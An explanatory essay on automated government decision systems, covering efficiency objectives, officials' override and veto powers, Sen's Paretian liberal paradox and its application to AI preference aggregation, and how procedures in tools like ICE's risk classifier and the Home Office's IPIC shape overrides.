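# Efficiency objectives and human override in automated government decisions

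## What government systems optimise and what a human override is

Governments use automated decision systems to award benefits, issue fines, choose which tax returns to check and ration scarce housing. An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends an official decision using fixed rules, a statistical model or an optimisation program. Each system has an objective, which is a quantity it is designed to maximise or minimise, such as cost, waiting time or predicted risk. An override occurs when an official replaces the system's result with a different one before the decision takes effect. Overrides can help people whose circumstances the designers did not foresee, but they also reduce the speed and uniformity for which agencies often buy the software.

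Suppose a homelessness service has one free place in transitional housing and two households that need it. The standing rule gives the place to the more vulnerable household, but the caseworker, who knows both, thinks the other would benefit more. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this choice. With invented numbers, say the place would raise household A from 20 to 25 on a wellbeing scale and household B from 40 to 60. The rule gives the place to A, which has the lower starting score. The caseworker would give it to B, which would gain 20 points rather than 5. The paper calls the difference between the two gains, here 15 points, the gain from discretion. It is zero whenever the neediest household would also benefit most. If benefit is unrelated to need, the rule and the caseworker disagree half the time when two households compete for a place, and nine times in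 ten when ten households do.

Nobody in this example has the facts wrong. The rule ranks by need, while the caseworker ranks by benefit and seeks the larger total, so overrides do not always sacrifice efficiency for kindness. Other disputes concern the score itself. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. When the workers departed from a risk score, they explained that the algorithm put too much weight on old records and on particular risk factors, and that it lacked context. A better score might satisfy them, but it would not resolve the housing dispute.

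### Three kinds of system

The oldest systems apply fixed rules. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, an analysis of 200 government uses, describes rules-based systems as long established, the use of machine learning as selective and the use of generative AI as limited. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) details a typical rules-based system, the one that issues Dutch speeding fines. A roadside camera photographs the number plate, and the central collection agency's computers turn the record into a fine. The fine for driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit is the same whatever the driver's reasons.

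Such a program sorts cases into classes and does not maximise anything. The objective lies outside the code, in the criteria the legislature chose and the agency's reasons for automating. It becomes visible in the cases left to people. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, report that computers decided 77% of Dutch child benefit cases in 2014. Civil servants handled the rest, some because of a possible fraud risk and some because of a foreign element, such as a birth abroad. In the foreign cases, the data were often missing, or a valid reading of the law was too complicated or expensive to turn into code. Cost was therefore one reason some parents had a civil servant handle their case.

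Predictive models produce a score, such as the risk that a pupil will drop out of school or that a taxpayer has underpaid. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) point out that a learning algorithm works only if its operators state its goal with mathematical precision. They count this in favour of automation because it arguably makes administration more accountable. But a precise goal for the prediction does not determine what the agency does with the score. The budget or cut-off that governs that decision often implies an objective that nobody has written down.

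Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, set out the arithmetic. An agency with B places ranks people in categories, serves the top category first and works down until the places run out. Everyone above that point gets a place and everyone below it gets none. In the category where the places run out, each person's chance is:

(B − number of people in higher categories) ÷ number of people in this category

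If an agency fills 100 places in order of priority from categories of 60, 80 and 200 people, their chances of getting a place are 100%, 50% and zero. If the budget falls to 60 places, the middle category's chance drops from 50% to zero, although nobody's score has changed. The agency could instead reserve a fixed share of places for each category, which Moon and Guha call weighted prioritization. With shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the original 100 places would give chances of about 83%, 38% and 10%. The people, the scores and the money are the same in both schemes, and the agency could not settle which to use by making the model more accurate.

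Some cut-offs don't depend on a budget. An agency that flags suspicious claims has to choose a threshold, and with a lower one it catches more fraud but also accuses more honest people. For this reason, *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* treats the acceptable error rate as a value judgement.

Solvers are programs that search possible allocations for the best one. A housing office might give a solver 200 households and 200 flats and look for the lowest total moving cost, on condition that no household gets a flat too small for it. Moving cost is the objective. The size rule is a constraint, a condition that every result must meet even if that raises the moving cost. The agency has to state its aims explicitly because the program will not run without them. *A Tale of Two Automated States* makes the same point about automated policy design, which requires authorities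 to set explicit objectives, boundary conditions and preferences. The placements in a solver's allocation also depend on one another. An official who moves one household to a different flat has to find somewhere else for the household already placed there, whereas cancelling one speeding fine does not affect any other fine.

### Four meanings of efficiency

Efficiency in a government system can mean several things. Pareto efficiency is a state in which no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Lower cost means spending less public money on each decision or result. Faster throughput means making more decisions in the same time. Consistency means that similar cases get similar decisions, which human offices often fail to deliver. Coglianese and Lai cite American disability benefits, where outcomes differ markedly from one official to another. Moon and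 Guha warn about the slogan of "doing more with less". If a programme has 100 places, ranking the claimants decides who gets them but does not add more places.

Tax audits show how much these meanings can differ. In an invented example, a tax agency can audit only one of two taxpayers, Ann and Bob. Ann has an 80% chance of having underpaid by $1,000, and auditing her by letter costs $50. Bob has a 40% chance of having underpaid by $20,000, and auditing him requires a visit that costs $1,000.

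- An agency that wants the most revenue picks Bob, with an expected $8,000 against Ann's $800.
- An agency that wants the most revenue per dollar spent picks Ann, who brings in $16 for each dollar against Bob's $8.
- Throughput also favours Ann, since an examiner can get through many letters in the time that one visit takes.
- Consistency, if it means that two people who hide the same sum face the same chance of an audit, forbids the agency to let the cost of the check decide.
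- Pareto efficiency cannot settle the matter, because moving the audit from Ann to Bob helps Ann and harms Bob.

Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, ran this kind of comparison on American tax data. They trained models on about 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and let each model select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average audit rate of those years. Models that predicted whether a taxpayer had understated the tax due by more than $200 concentrated audits on people with lower and middle incomes, and the more flexible and accurate versions did so more. Models that predicted the amount of underpayment shifted audits towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. Selecting by return on audit cost sent nearly all audits to people with low incomes, whose tax returns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can usually check by mail.

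These are simulations, and the IRS keeps its own models confidential, but its actual audit record is consistent with them. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it did not consider race when selecting whom to audit. Among people who claim the earned income tax credit, a payment for low-paid workers, the gap came largely from a policy of prioritising overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. The paper found that targeting total underreported tax instead would reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black and detect more noncompliance. Each audit would cost more, however, so the IRS could defend either policy as efficient.

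### Override, veto, review and shutdown

An override requires a default, the result that takes effect if nobody intervenes. In *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a 2026 review of empirical studies, Putri and Syahrina borrow a four-step scale from the researcher Boos. At the first step, the software only prepares information. At the second, it suggests a decision, which an official must approve or override. At the third, it carries out its decision unless an official steps in, and at the fourth it decides alone. Officials can override the software at both the second and third steps, but if they do nothing, the case stays undecided at the second step and the software's decision takes effect at the third.

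A veto right is a recognised power to block a result. Its holder may have no say in what replaces the result, while an official who overrides a result both blocks and replaces it. Review is the re-examination of a decision by the agency, a tribunal or a court after it has been made. That timing matters to the person concerned. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the European Union's own institutions, calls the time before an output takes effect the critical window, because an operator can still prevent harm then. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) applies this to simple rule-based systems as well as to AI.

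Switching a system off stops it for every case at once, and the agency must then decide those cases some other way. Court review can have nearly the same effect. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes a challenge by a think tank and a campaign group to the automated vetting of applicants for South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. The High Court found the vetting system itself unconstitutional and invalid. The Supreme Court of Appeal will hear the government's appeal.

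Three parties may hold a veto. An official can block the result in an individual case, though Australia removed this power from the officials who carry out its aged care assessments. The affected person, who may know facts that no database holds, can sometimes refuse a result, as when a housing applicant turns down a flat. A public body, such as a parliament, a regulator or a court, can block a rule or a whole system for everyone, but it seldom sees an individual case in time to intervene.

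People who advise on an automated system may have no power to override it. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Officials who do have formal authority to override a system may not use it, because they fear the consequences if the machine turns out to have been right. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result even when there is good reason to doubt it, weakens human override further. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's result even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. Lawyers therefore ask whether there was meaningful human involvement, that is, whether a person took a real part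 in the decision or only signed it.

### How discretion moved from the caseworker to the designer

Overriding is one use of discretion, the room the law leaves an official to choose between several lawful decisions. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Lipsky used the title's term for agencies whose workers deal directly with the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions, such as schools, police and welfare departments, and lower courts. Lipsky argued that these workers' decisions and routines "effectively become the public policies they carry out". The tension between judging individual cases and handling large numbers of them existed before these decisions were automated. Lipsky contrasted a drill sergeant, who is at ease with mass processing, with street-level workers, who have to respond to individuals and still get through the queue.

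Bovens and Zouridis traced how computers changed the Dutch student grants office. At first its officials knew many applicants personally and judged each one's talent and means. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and gave girls less than boys, reasoning that girls could sew their own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for university without help.

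Mechanisation began in the mid-1960s, and each step the office automated forced it to standardise the earlier ones. By the early 1980s officers could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice they pressed a button to accept it. Under a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. Officers had therefore lost the override they once held on paper, and students had only a right to review. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy, in which staff still handle cases but through a program that largely fixes the outcome. Later, students entered their own data and the clerks began to disappear as well. In the resulting system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and staff build it, maintain it and answer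 complaints.

The change moved discretion to the designers, who decide what a vague term in the law means and which databases to link. The student finance system, for example, used a reading of the travel expense rules that the administrative court later rejected. A designer's misreading can affect every student in the country, while a caseworker's harms only that caseworker's clients. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues saw the designers' discretion growing. Developers at the Dutch fines agency were proposing their own new applications, and data analysts were looking for the patterns that mark a tax return as suspect. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve the changes, but in the child benefit and income tax systems, even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the old software around them.

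The public also benefited from this. Bovens and Zouridis remark that an expert system does not look out of the window to see whether the applicant came by car. They cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when software fully supported them. Most of the remaining errors arose where the software gave only partial support and civil servants relied on it too heavily. They conclude that the screen-level arrangement, in which a person is nominally in charge of a largely automated decision, may be the worst of the three.

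Their account applies to large agencies that process thousands of similar cases under detailed law. The pattern is less uniform elsewhere. Putri and Syahrina compared 21 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found that officials lost most discretion in employment services and kept most in policing, although the policing finding comes from a single study.

In the most automated systems, the software also determines which cases a human sees. Computers decide about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that the Dutch submit each year, and fraud-risk rules select the rest for an official. A taxpayer who has unusual circumstances but whose return does not look suspicious never reaches anyone who could override the result. Bovens and Zouridis proposed hardship clauses that would let such people raise circumstances that do not fit the algorithm, and a guarantee that a member of staff would assess their situation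 on request.

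## Why choosing the most efficient option can violate a veto

A council that respects people's right to refuse a service may deliver a result that all of them like less than another it could have delivered. This can happen even with accurate data and working software. The economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that no method of collective choice can always respect both personal rights and unanimous wishes. Sen began from a common complaint that majority voting is illiberal. If you want pink walls in your own home, society should let you have them, even if most of your neighbours would prefer white.

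### Sen's theorem

Sen asked a method of social choice to meet three conditions:

- **Unrestricted preferences.** The method must work however people happen to rank the options.
- **The Pareto principle.** If everyone prefers x to y, the method must not choose y while x is available.
- **Minimal liberty.** At least two people each have a private matter to decide. For each of them there is a pair of options that differ only in that matter, and whichever of the two the person prefers must also rank higher for society.

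No method meets all three. To see why, suppose a council has one device that monitors a home for falls and alerts a call centre. It can install the device in Ann's home (a), install it in Ben's home (b) or leave it in the store (c). Each resident has the right to decide whether the device comes into their own home or stays in the store. Ann dislikes monitoring and would prefer that nobody had the device, but she would rather have it herself than see Ben live with it, so she ranks the options c, a, b from best to worst. Ben thinks Ann is more likely to fall, but he would rather take the device himself than leave it unused, so he ranks them a, b, c.

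- Options a and c differ only in Ann's home, and Ann prefers c, so c ranks above a.
- Options b and c differ only in Ben's home, and Ben prefers b, so b ranks above c.
- Ann and Ben both prefer a to b, so a ranks above b.

The ranking is circular, with a above b, b above c, and c above a. Whichever option the council chooses, another ranks above it. Sakamoto (2024), in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, describes Sen's result as a violation of acyclicity, the requirement that a ranking contain no such circles. Only an acyclic ranking guarantees that every finite set of options contains one that no other option beats.

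The proof still works if the two rights do not share option c. Suppose Ann decides between w and x, and Ben decides between y and z. If Ann ranks the four options z, w, x, y from best to worst and Ben ranks them x, y, z, w, then Ann's right puts w above x and Ben's puts y above z. Both of them prefer x to y and z to w, so every option ranks below another. If Ann and Ben had rights over the same pair, their rights would conflict whenever they disagreed about it.

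In the example, each resident has views about the other's home. If Ann cared only about her own, she would have no reason to prefer a to b, and the circle would not form. *Paretian Efficiency, Rawlsian Justice and the Nozick Theory of Rights* (Mezzetti, 1987) proves a general version of this. Under certain conditions on how preferences are built up, rights and efficiency are compatible as long as nobody cares about anyone else's private affairs. That is unlikely to hold among people who share a stairwell or pay taxes towards each other's care.

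The power only to refuse is also weaker than the right in Sen's theorem. If Ben can decline the device but cannot insist on having it, nothing ranks b above c. The council can leave the device in the store, which suits Ann, and no other option would be better for both. With two devices, however, the power to refuse is enough to cause the problem again. Suppose each device also detects smoke, and each resident values having one at home at −1, because it is a nuisance, and having one next door at +2. The table gives Ann's result first and Ben's second.

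| | Ben accepts | Ben refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Ann refuses | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each of them does better by refusing, whatever the other does. So both refuse and get nothing, although both would prefer that they both accept. A council that maximised their welfare would override both refusals and install two devices.

### Replies to the theorem

In an early reply, the economists Hillinger and Lapham argued that Sen had misdescribed liberty. They held that there is no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects the welfare of others. On that view, Ann has no right to refuse, because Ben minds. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, answered that this kind of liberalism would protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected, and so would add nothing to the Pareto principle. His answer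 is convincing for public services, because a right of refusal is not a veto if it lapses whenever the agency or a neighbour would like a different result.

Another way out is to give up the first condition and assume that troublesome combinations of preferences do not arise. This approach suits legal rights poorly, because the law grants them before anyone knows what people will want. A similar difficulty arises in the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican account of freedom, on which people are free if nobody has arbitrary power over them. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* finds that this kind of freedom also leads to a version of Sen's paradox, and that restricting preferences does not offer an easy escape.

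The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should keep their rights but waive them where insisting would backfire. Suppose Ann insists on c over a. Ben's right then replaces c with b, the result she likes least, so she does better to waive her right and accept a. Ben has no such reason to waive his, since c is already his last choice. Once Ann waives her right, a ranks above b and b above c, so the council installs the device in Ann's home. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, confirms that Gibbard's version of the libertarian claim is consistent with Sen's other conditions.

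*The Distribution of Rights in Society* describes Gibbard's solution as a weakening of the idea of a right. The rankings alone determine whether Ann waives her right, so she never has to agree to anything. A council that used this scheme could put a monitor in the home of someone who had said no, on the grounds that she would have liked the alternative even less. An actual agreement between Ann and Ben would be easier to defend. In the case with two devices, though, each would be tempted to sign and then unplug the device, so the agreement would work only if they also gave up the right to change their minds.

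Gibbard also showed that rights can conflict with one another even without the Pareto principle. Suppose there are two devices. Ann wants one only if Ben has one, because she doesn't want to be singled out. Ben wants one only if Ann has none, because he thinks one is enough for the building. If both have devices, Ben wants his removed. Once it is gone, Ann wants hers removed too. Then Ben wants one again, so Ann does as well, and the cycle repeats. According to Mezzetti, Gibbard's remedy was to enforce only unconditional preferences, which are those about one's own affairs that hold whatever other people do. Most refusals of public services are probably unconditional. But the refusals in the table are unconditional too, and they still lead to a result that both residents dislike.

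Robert Nozick, a libertarian philosopher, objected in 1974 to treating rights as part of a social ranking. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, he wrote that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made". On this account, Ann's refusal removes option a before the council compares the options. If Ben may claim the device, the result is option b, even though Ann and Ben would both have preferred option a.

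This removes the circle, because the council no longer ranks a against the other options, but it does not remove the loss. Mezzetti points out that Nozick's scheme can still produce inefficient outcomes, and that Nozick accepts them because they come from the right rules. Mezzetti doubts that rights should always prevail, and offers a compromise in which the Pareto principle applies only to public matters. Ann and Ben would each decide about their own home, and their shared preference would settle only common questions, such as which company runs the call centre. Of these replies, Nozick's is the closest to how software handles a veto, because a solver can treat a refusal as a constraint and then optimise over the remaining options.

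Other writers describe rights with a game form, which lists the moves open to each person and the outcome of each combination of moves. Ann's right is then her freedom to choose "refuse", whatever anyone prefers. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara (2003), in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights*, trace this approach through several writers and note that those writers did not expect it to remove the conflict. Later work found natural versions of Sen's impossibility for game forms too. The table above is a small game form, and its only stable result is that both residents refuse.

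The account fits the law better, since a statute usually sets out what a person may do and not how society should rank the results. But the account doesn't settle who gets which moves. Sen made this objection in 1992, and Gotoh and colleagues illustrate it with a smoker and a non-smoker who share a public space. Nobody disputes that each may choose the colour of their own shirt. But one rule could give the smoker a right to smoke and another could give the non-smoker a right to clean air, and nothing in the form of the game favours either. A monitor with a camera that covers a shared landing raises the same question. Gotoh and colleagues suggest that people should rank outcomes together with the rules that produce them, and they work out when a society could assign rights this way without a dictator or a breach of the Pareto principle.

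Ann sees surveillance where Ben sees safety, but accounting for such differences does not resolve the problem. The science blog Mapping Ignorance reports a result by the philosopher Hun Chung that individual rights can still conflict with the Pareto principle even if the theory allows people to describe and understand the same events differently. *The preference lattice* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) studies rules under which society may rank certain options above others only if every individual consents. Most such rules lead to an impossibility like Sen's, but the paper identifies some natural ones that do not. An agency may therefore be able to design consent rules that never conflict with unanimous wishes, but it cannot take this for granted.

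### Applying the theorem to AI systems

Two recent works apply this theory to AI. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, considers reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a language model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. When the raters disagree, somebody has to combine their rankings. Mishra first applies a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied voting rules for three or more options. Arrow proved that if a rule respects unanimous preferences, always gives a consistent ranking, and ranks any two options without regard to a third, it must let one voter decide everything.

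With one set of votes that Mishra lists, the answer a model learns depends on the voting rule. In it, 30% of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, while 45% rank them 2, 3, 1 and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. If the answer with the most first choices wins, the model learns answer 2. If the answer with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, answer 1 wins with 55%. Head-to-head votes produce no overall winner, because 55% prefer answer 1 to answer 2, 75% prefer 2 to 3, and 70% prefer 3 to 1. Mishra therefore wants developers to publish their voting rule in the model card, the fact sheet that accompanies a model.

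Mishra draws a stronger conclusion from Sen's theorem, that no democratic use of the method can respect the private ethical preferences of more than one rater. Mishra's example does not work as printed. Two raters rank three statements about a political party, one as 3, 1, 2 and the other as 2, 3, 1, and the rights that Mishra assigns them yield the consistent order 2, 3, 1. The order would be circular if the second rater's ranking were 1, 2, 3. The theorem is sound, but it establishes only that every method will fail for some combination of preferences. Mishra's claim that a model must be misaligned with every user in some respect does not follow.

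A sentence that a model shows to millions of people is also probably not anyone's private affair in the way that a bedroom wall is. The argument is more persuasive where a model can answer each user differently. Mishra's recommendation suits that case, since it favours aligning models with the preferences of particular groups over building a single model for everyone.

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, evaluate systems using social choice theory, which Mishra used to prove a limit. They treat a deployed system as a function that takes a case and the stated preferences of everyone with a stake in it and returns an outcome, which lets them apply tests from voting theory. One of these tests, participation, requires that people never get a worse outcome because they stated their preferences. No complex system will pass such a test every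 time, so they propose counting how often it fails. For the Pareto test, they suggest comparing the outcome with the one the system would have produced if it had ignored everyone's preferences. If the people concerned prefer the outcome that ignored their preferences, consulting them made things worse.

Bachmann and colleagues list tests for equal treatment, participation, unanimity, majority support, Pareto efficiency, and fairness over time and between groups, but none for individual rights. If the council installs the device in Ann's home, that decision overrides her refusal but still passes the tests for unanimity, majority support and Pareto efficiency, because no other option is better for both residents or preferred by a majority. Bachmann and colleagues warn that a Pareto-efficient outcome can be ideal for one person and terrible for everyone else. An agency that adopted their tests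 would also need to count the refusals it overrides.

They do allow for collective vetoes. Before anyone builds a system, the people it will affect could vote on whether to have it, or set minimum standards it must meet before launch. For numerical standards, they recommend methods based on the median, which extreme demands can hardly shift. Suppose five groups propose maximum error rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 20%. The median is 3%, and it stays there if the last group raises its figure to 50%, while the average rises from 6.2% to 12.2%. For technical designs, they suggest using people's preferences mainly to rule out unacceptable options. One such method is the proportional veto, which lets a group block a share of the options roughly equal to its share of the voters.

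### The price of an official's veto

Sen's theorem concerns private rights, and an official's override is not a private right. A caseworker who moves the device from Ann to Ben is not deciding anything about the caseworker's own home. The theorem is also about Pareto efficiency, whereas agencies usually mean something else by efficiency, most often lower cost. The cheapest result may not be Pareto efficient. If a solver allocates flats at the lowest moving cost, two households may each prefer the other's flat and be glad to pay the extra $50 that a swap would cost. If an official overrides the solver and lets them pay to swap, both households are better off at no cost to the public.

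For an official's veto the right tool is constrained optimisation, the search for the best option among those that meet a set of conditions. Suppose a benefits agency wants to move its offices and has three possible sites. Compared with staying put, site A saves $10 million, site B saves $7 million and site C saves $4 million. The price of a veto is the saving it gives up:

price of the veto = best saving among all sites − best saving among the sites still allowed

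A veto can't make the best available site more efficient, because every site still allowed was already on the original list.

| Sites vetoed | Site chosen | Saving | Price of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | $10 million | – |
| B | A | $10 million | $0 |
| A | B | $7 million | $3 million |
| A and B | C | $4 million | $6 million |

A veto on B alone costs nothing, because the agency was not going to choose B. A veto binds when it changes the agency's choice, and a binding veto costs money unless the best remaining site costs the same as the blocked one. Vetoing A alone costs $3 million, but vetoing both A and B costs $6 million. Two officials who each block one site can therefore add more to the cost than either would expect from their own decision.

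An agency therefore cannot use the system's own score to judge whether its officials' vetoes are wise. If the software finds the highest-scoring option, no veto can raise the score and almost every binding veto will lower it, whether the official is brilliant or careless.

Suppose site A is far from any bus route, and the extra journeys and missed appointments would cost claimants $5 million. The software counts only the agency's spending, so it omits this cost. With the cost included, site A is worth $5 million and site B is worth $7 million, so the veto that appeared to lose $3 million actually gains $2 million.

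The official also has to consider what the software leaves out about the alternative. A veto on A in favour of B is worthwhile only if A's unmeasured harm exceeds B's by more than the price of the veto. If site B had an unmeasured harm of $3 million, it would be worth $4 million, and blocking A would lose $1 million after all. The price can't show that a veto is wrong, but it is useful as a figure the official has to argue against. Anyone who wants to block site A should be able to explain why the software has missed at least $3 million of harm. Without this requirement, an official could justify almost any veto by citing an unmeasured harm, even if the real reason was that a friend owned property near site B.

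If the agency can estimate the harm in dollars in advance, it doesn't need a veto, because it can subtract $5 million from site A's saving and the software will choose B. Vetoes are more useful for harms that appear only in particular cases, or that people cannot agree how to weigh. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that such harms are common in high-stakes decisions. For example, a system that rations doctors' time and laboratory tests has to trade some patients' length of life against others' quality of life, whether or not its designers say so. Eckersley concludes that neither software nor rigidly rule-bound bureaucracies should make such decisions using an objective that ranks every possible outcome.

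One alternative is an objective that leaves some pairs of options unranked. Suppose the agency knows only that the harm at site A lies between $1 million and $6 million, which makes site A worth between $4 million and $9 million. The software can rank B above C, but it cannot rank A against B, and it could leave that choice to a person. Eckersley also proved that when principles force a ranking into a circle, leaving one comparison open is never enough to break the circle. With Ann and Ben, a council that ranks a above b and b above c has already ranked a above c, so it cannot leave that comparison open. It has to suspend at least two of the three claims. If it upholds Ann's refusal, it must suspend both Ben's claim to the device and the preference that they share.

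The other alternative is to attach probabilities to the competing judgments. An official seldom knows that a site carries a hidden harm, and has to act on a suspicion. Let p be the chance that site A really carries the harm of $5 million, and suppose that otherwise it carries none. A veto gains $2 million if the official is right and loses $3 million if not, so on average, in millions of dollars, it is worth:

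2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

Vetoing an option on suspicion has a positive expected value only if p, the probability that the suspicion is correct, is above 60%. Officials whose suspicions are correct half the time would cost the public an average of $500,000 per veto, even though half of their vetoes would prevent a real harm.

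## How procedure makes an override easy or costly to use

The 60% break-even point for a veto reflects only gains and losses to the public. An override also places a burden on the official, who may have to spend extra minutes at the keyboard, fill in a form or persuade a supervisor. The agency controls this burden through its procedures, which determine which options appear on the screen, what happens if nobody acts, who has to give reasons, who has to approve a change, how long a case may take and what managers do with the record. It can change all of these without changing the official's legal power to override.

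The extra time each override takes adds up across a caseload. Suppose a caseworker has four hours to check 60 recommendations, or four minutes for each. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, but rejecting it takes three more minutes because the caseworker has to enter a reason and update a second database. If ten of the 60 are wrong, rejecting them takes an extra half hour, enough time to check seven or eight other cases. A caseworker whose manager counts completed cases therefore has a reason to accept doubtful recommendations.

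### The options on the screen

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to recommend whom to detain while their immigration cases are pending. The tool scores the risk that a person will abscond or endanger the public, and an officer accepts or overrides its recommendation. According to The Intercept (2020), the tool could originally recommend detention, bond (a payment that secures release) or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE removed the bond option in 2015 and the release option in 2017.

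The ABA Journal reported that the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, said it had removed "release" to match a presidential order against "catch and release". An ICE spokesperson said the tool could still make recommendations on bond, which conflicts with the records The Intercept described. ICE also pointed out that its staff could still override the tool, so officers had formally lost no power.

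Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions just before and just after the change on 5 June 2017. The share of people whom ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. After the change, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and officers departed from that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

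Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the tool's recommendations to release but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Criminal judges can show the opposite pattern. In one bail setting that Hausman cites, judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

The missing option may not explain the whole drop. On the same day, ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two thirds, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to supervisors, so they may have read the new output as an instruction. In either case, ICE halved releases by editing software, without taking away anyone's authority to release. Hausman argues that an agency should announce such a policy change as openly as any other.

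The British Home Office's Electronic Monitoring Review Tool had a similar gap. Officials used it in quarterly reviews of migrants who wore GPS ankle tags as a condition of bail. *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by the campaign group Privacy International to the UK's data protection regulator, describes the tool from documents that the Home Office released. The tool could recommend that a person keep the tag or move to a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner, but not that tracking end. The review forms it generated had no standard text for ending tracking either, although the training materials told caseworkers to consider whether tagging was proportionate at all.

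Over three months in 2023, the Home Office used the tool in every review and ended tracking altogether in 0.9% of cases. There is no baseline from before the tool, so we cannot tell from this figure how many more people would have been taken off tracking if more options had been available. The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool saved work. But a letter it sent to a law firm in May 2024 referred to a recommendation from an automated support tool.

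In the United States, a broader policy has since left officers little to decide where it applies, whatever the tool recommends. ICE issued guidance in July 2025, listed in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE issues memo eliminating bond hearings for undocumented immigrants*, under which people who entered the country without inspection stay in detention without a bond hearing, however long ago they arrived. More than 300 judges had rejected the policy by February 2026, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Jayapal (2026). Appeals courts have split, with the Fifth Circuit upholding the policy that month and the Second Circuit rejecting it in April, according to Montoya-Galvez (2026) in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*.

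### Defaults and one-sided reasons

The Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC) shows how an agency can keep every option available while making one easier to choose. The Home Office first piloted it in 2016. The tool applies fixed rules to case records and recommends the next enforcement step for a person without immigration status, such as preparing their removal or moving them to digital reporting. A caseworker can accept or reject each recommendation and, under several sets of rules, put it on hold.

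Privacy International found that every set of IPIC rules it examined requires caseworkers to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. Caseworkers choose the reason from a drop-down menu that includes "reason not listed", and can add details in an optional box. Under the rules for preparing removals, they also have 20 days to reverse a rejection but only five to reverse an acceptance, which gives them more time to change a decision in favour of enforcement than against it.

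The formal default is inaction, because IPIC cannot proceed until somebody accepts. This makes it safer than a system whose decision takes effect unless an official steps in. But the default only affects cases that nobody acts on. A caseworker who has to clear a list will act on every case, so which option takes less effort matters more than the default.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling on a freedom of information request, records the Home Office's position that staff are encouraged to reject unsuitable recommendations and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Accepting a recommendation also takes work, since staff must enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens. Rejecting one can require an update there too, to stop the tool from recommending the same person again. The extra effort of rejecting may therefore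 be small, but nobody has published timings.

The two sides also disagree about what the tool does. The Home Office says that IPIC only identifies which case a caseworker should look at next, and the ICO accepted this. Privacy International replies that the Home Office itself told the borders inspectorate that the tool's interventions included "detention on reporting", which means detaining people when they come to sign in. Choosing whom to consider for detention is consequential even if an official makes the final decision. In its notice, the ICO decided only which documents the Home Office could withhold. Whether the Home Office's human checks were adequate is part of the complaint that Privacy International filed in August 2025. Privacy International's public summary of the case, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, gave no outcome as of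 May 2026.

Requiring officials to explain rejections helps to identify problems in the rules or the data, according to the IPIC manuals. An agency learns more from a disagreement than from another routine acceptance. Paperwork can also improve decisions. Hausman cites research by Mummolo on the New York police, who made fewer street stops after a procedural change required more documentation for each one. A larger share of their searches then found contraband, which suggests that officers had dropped the weaker ones.

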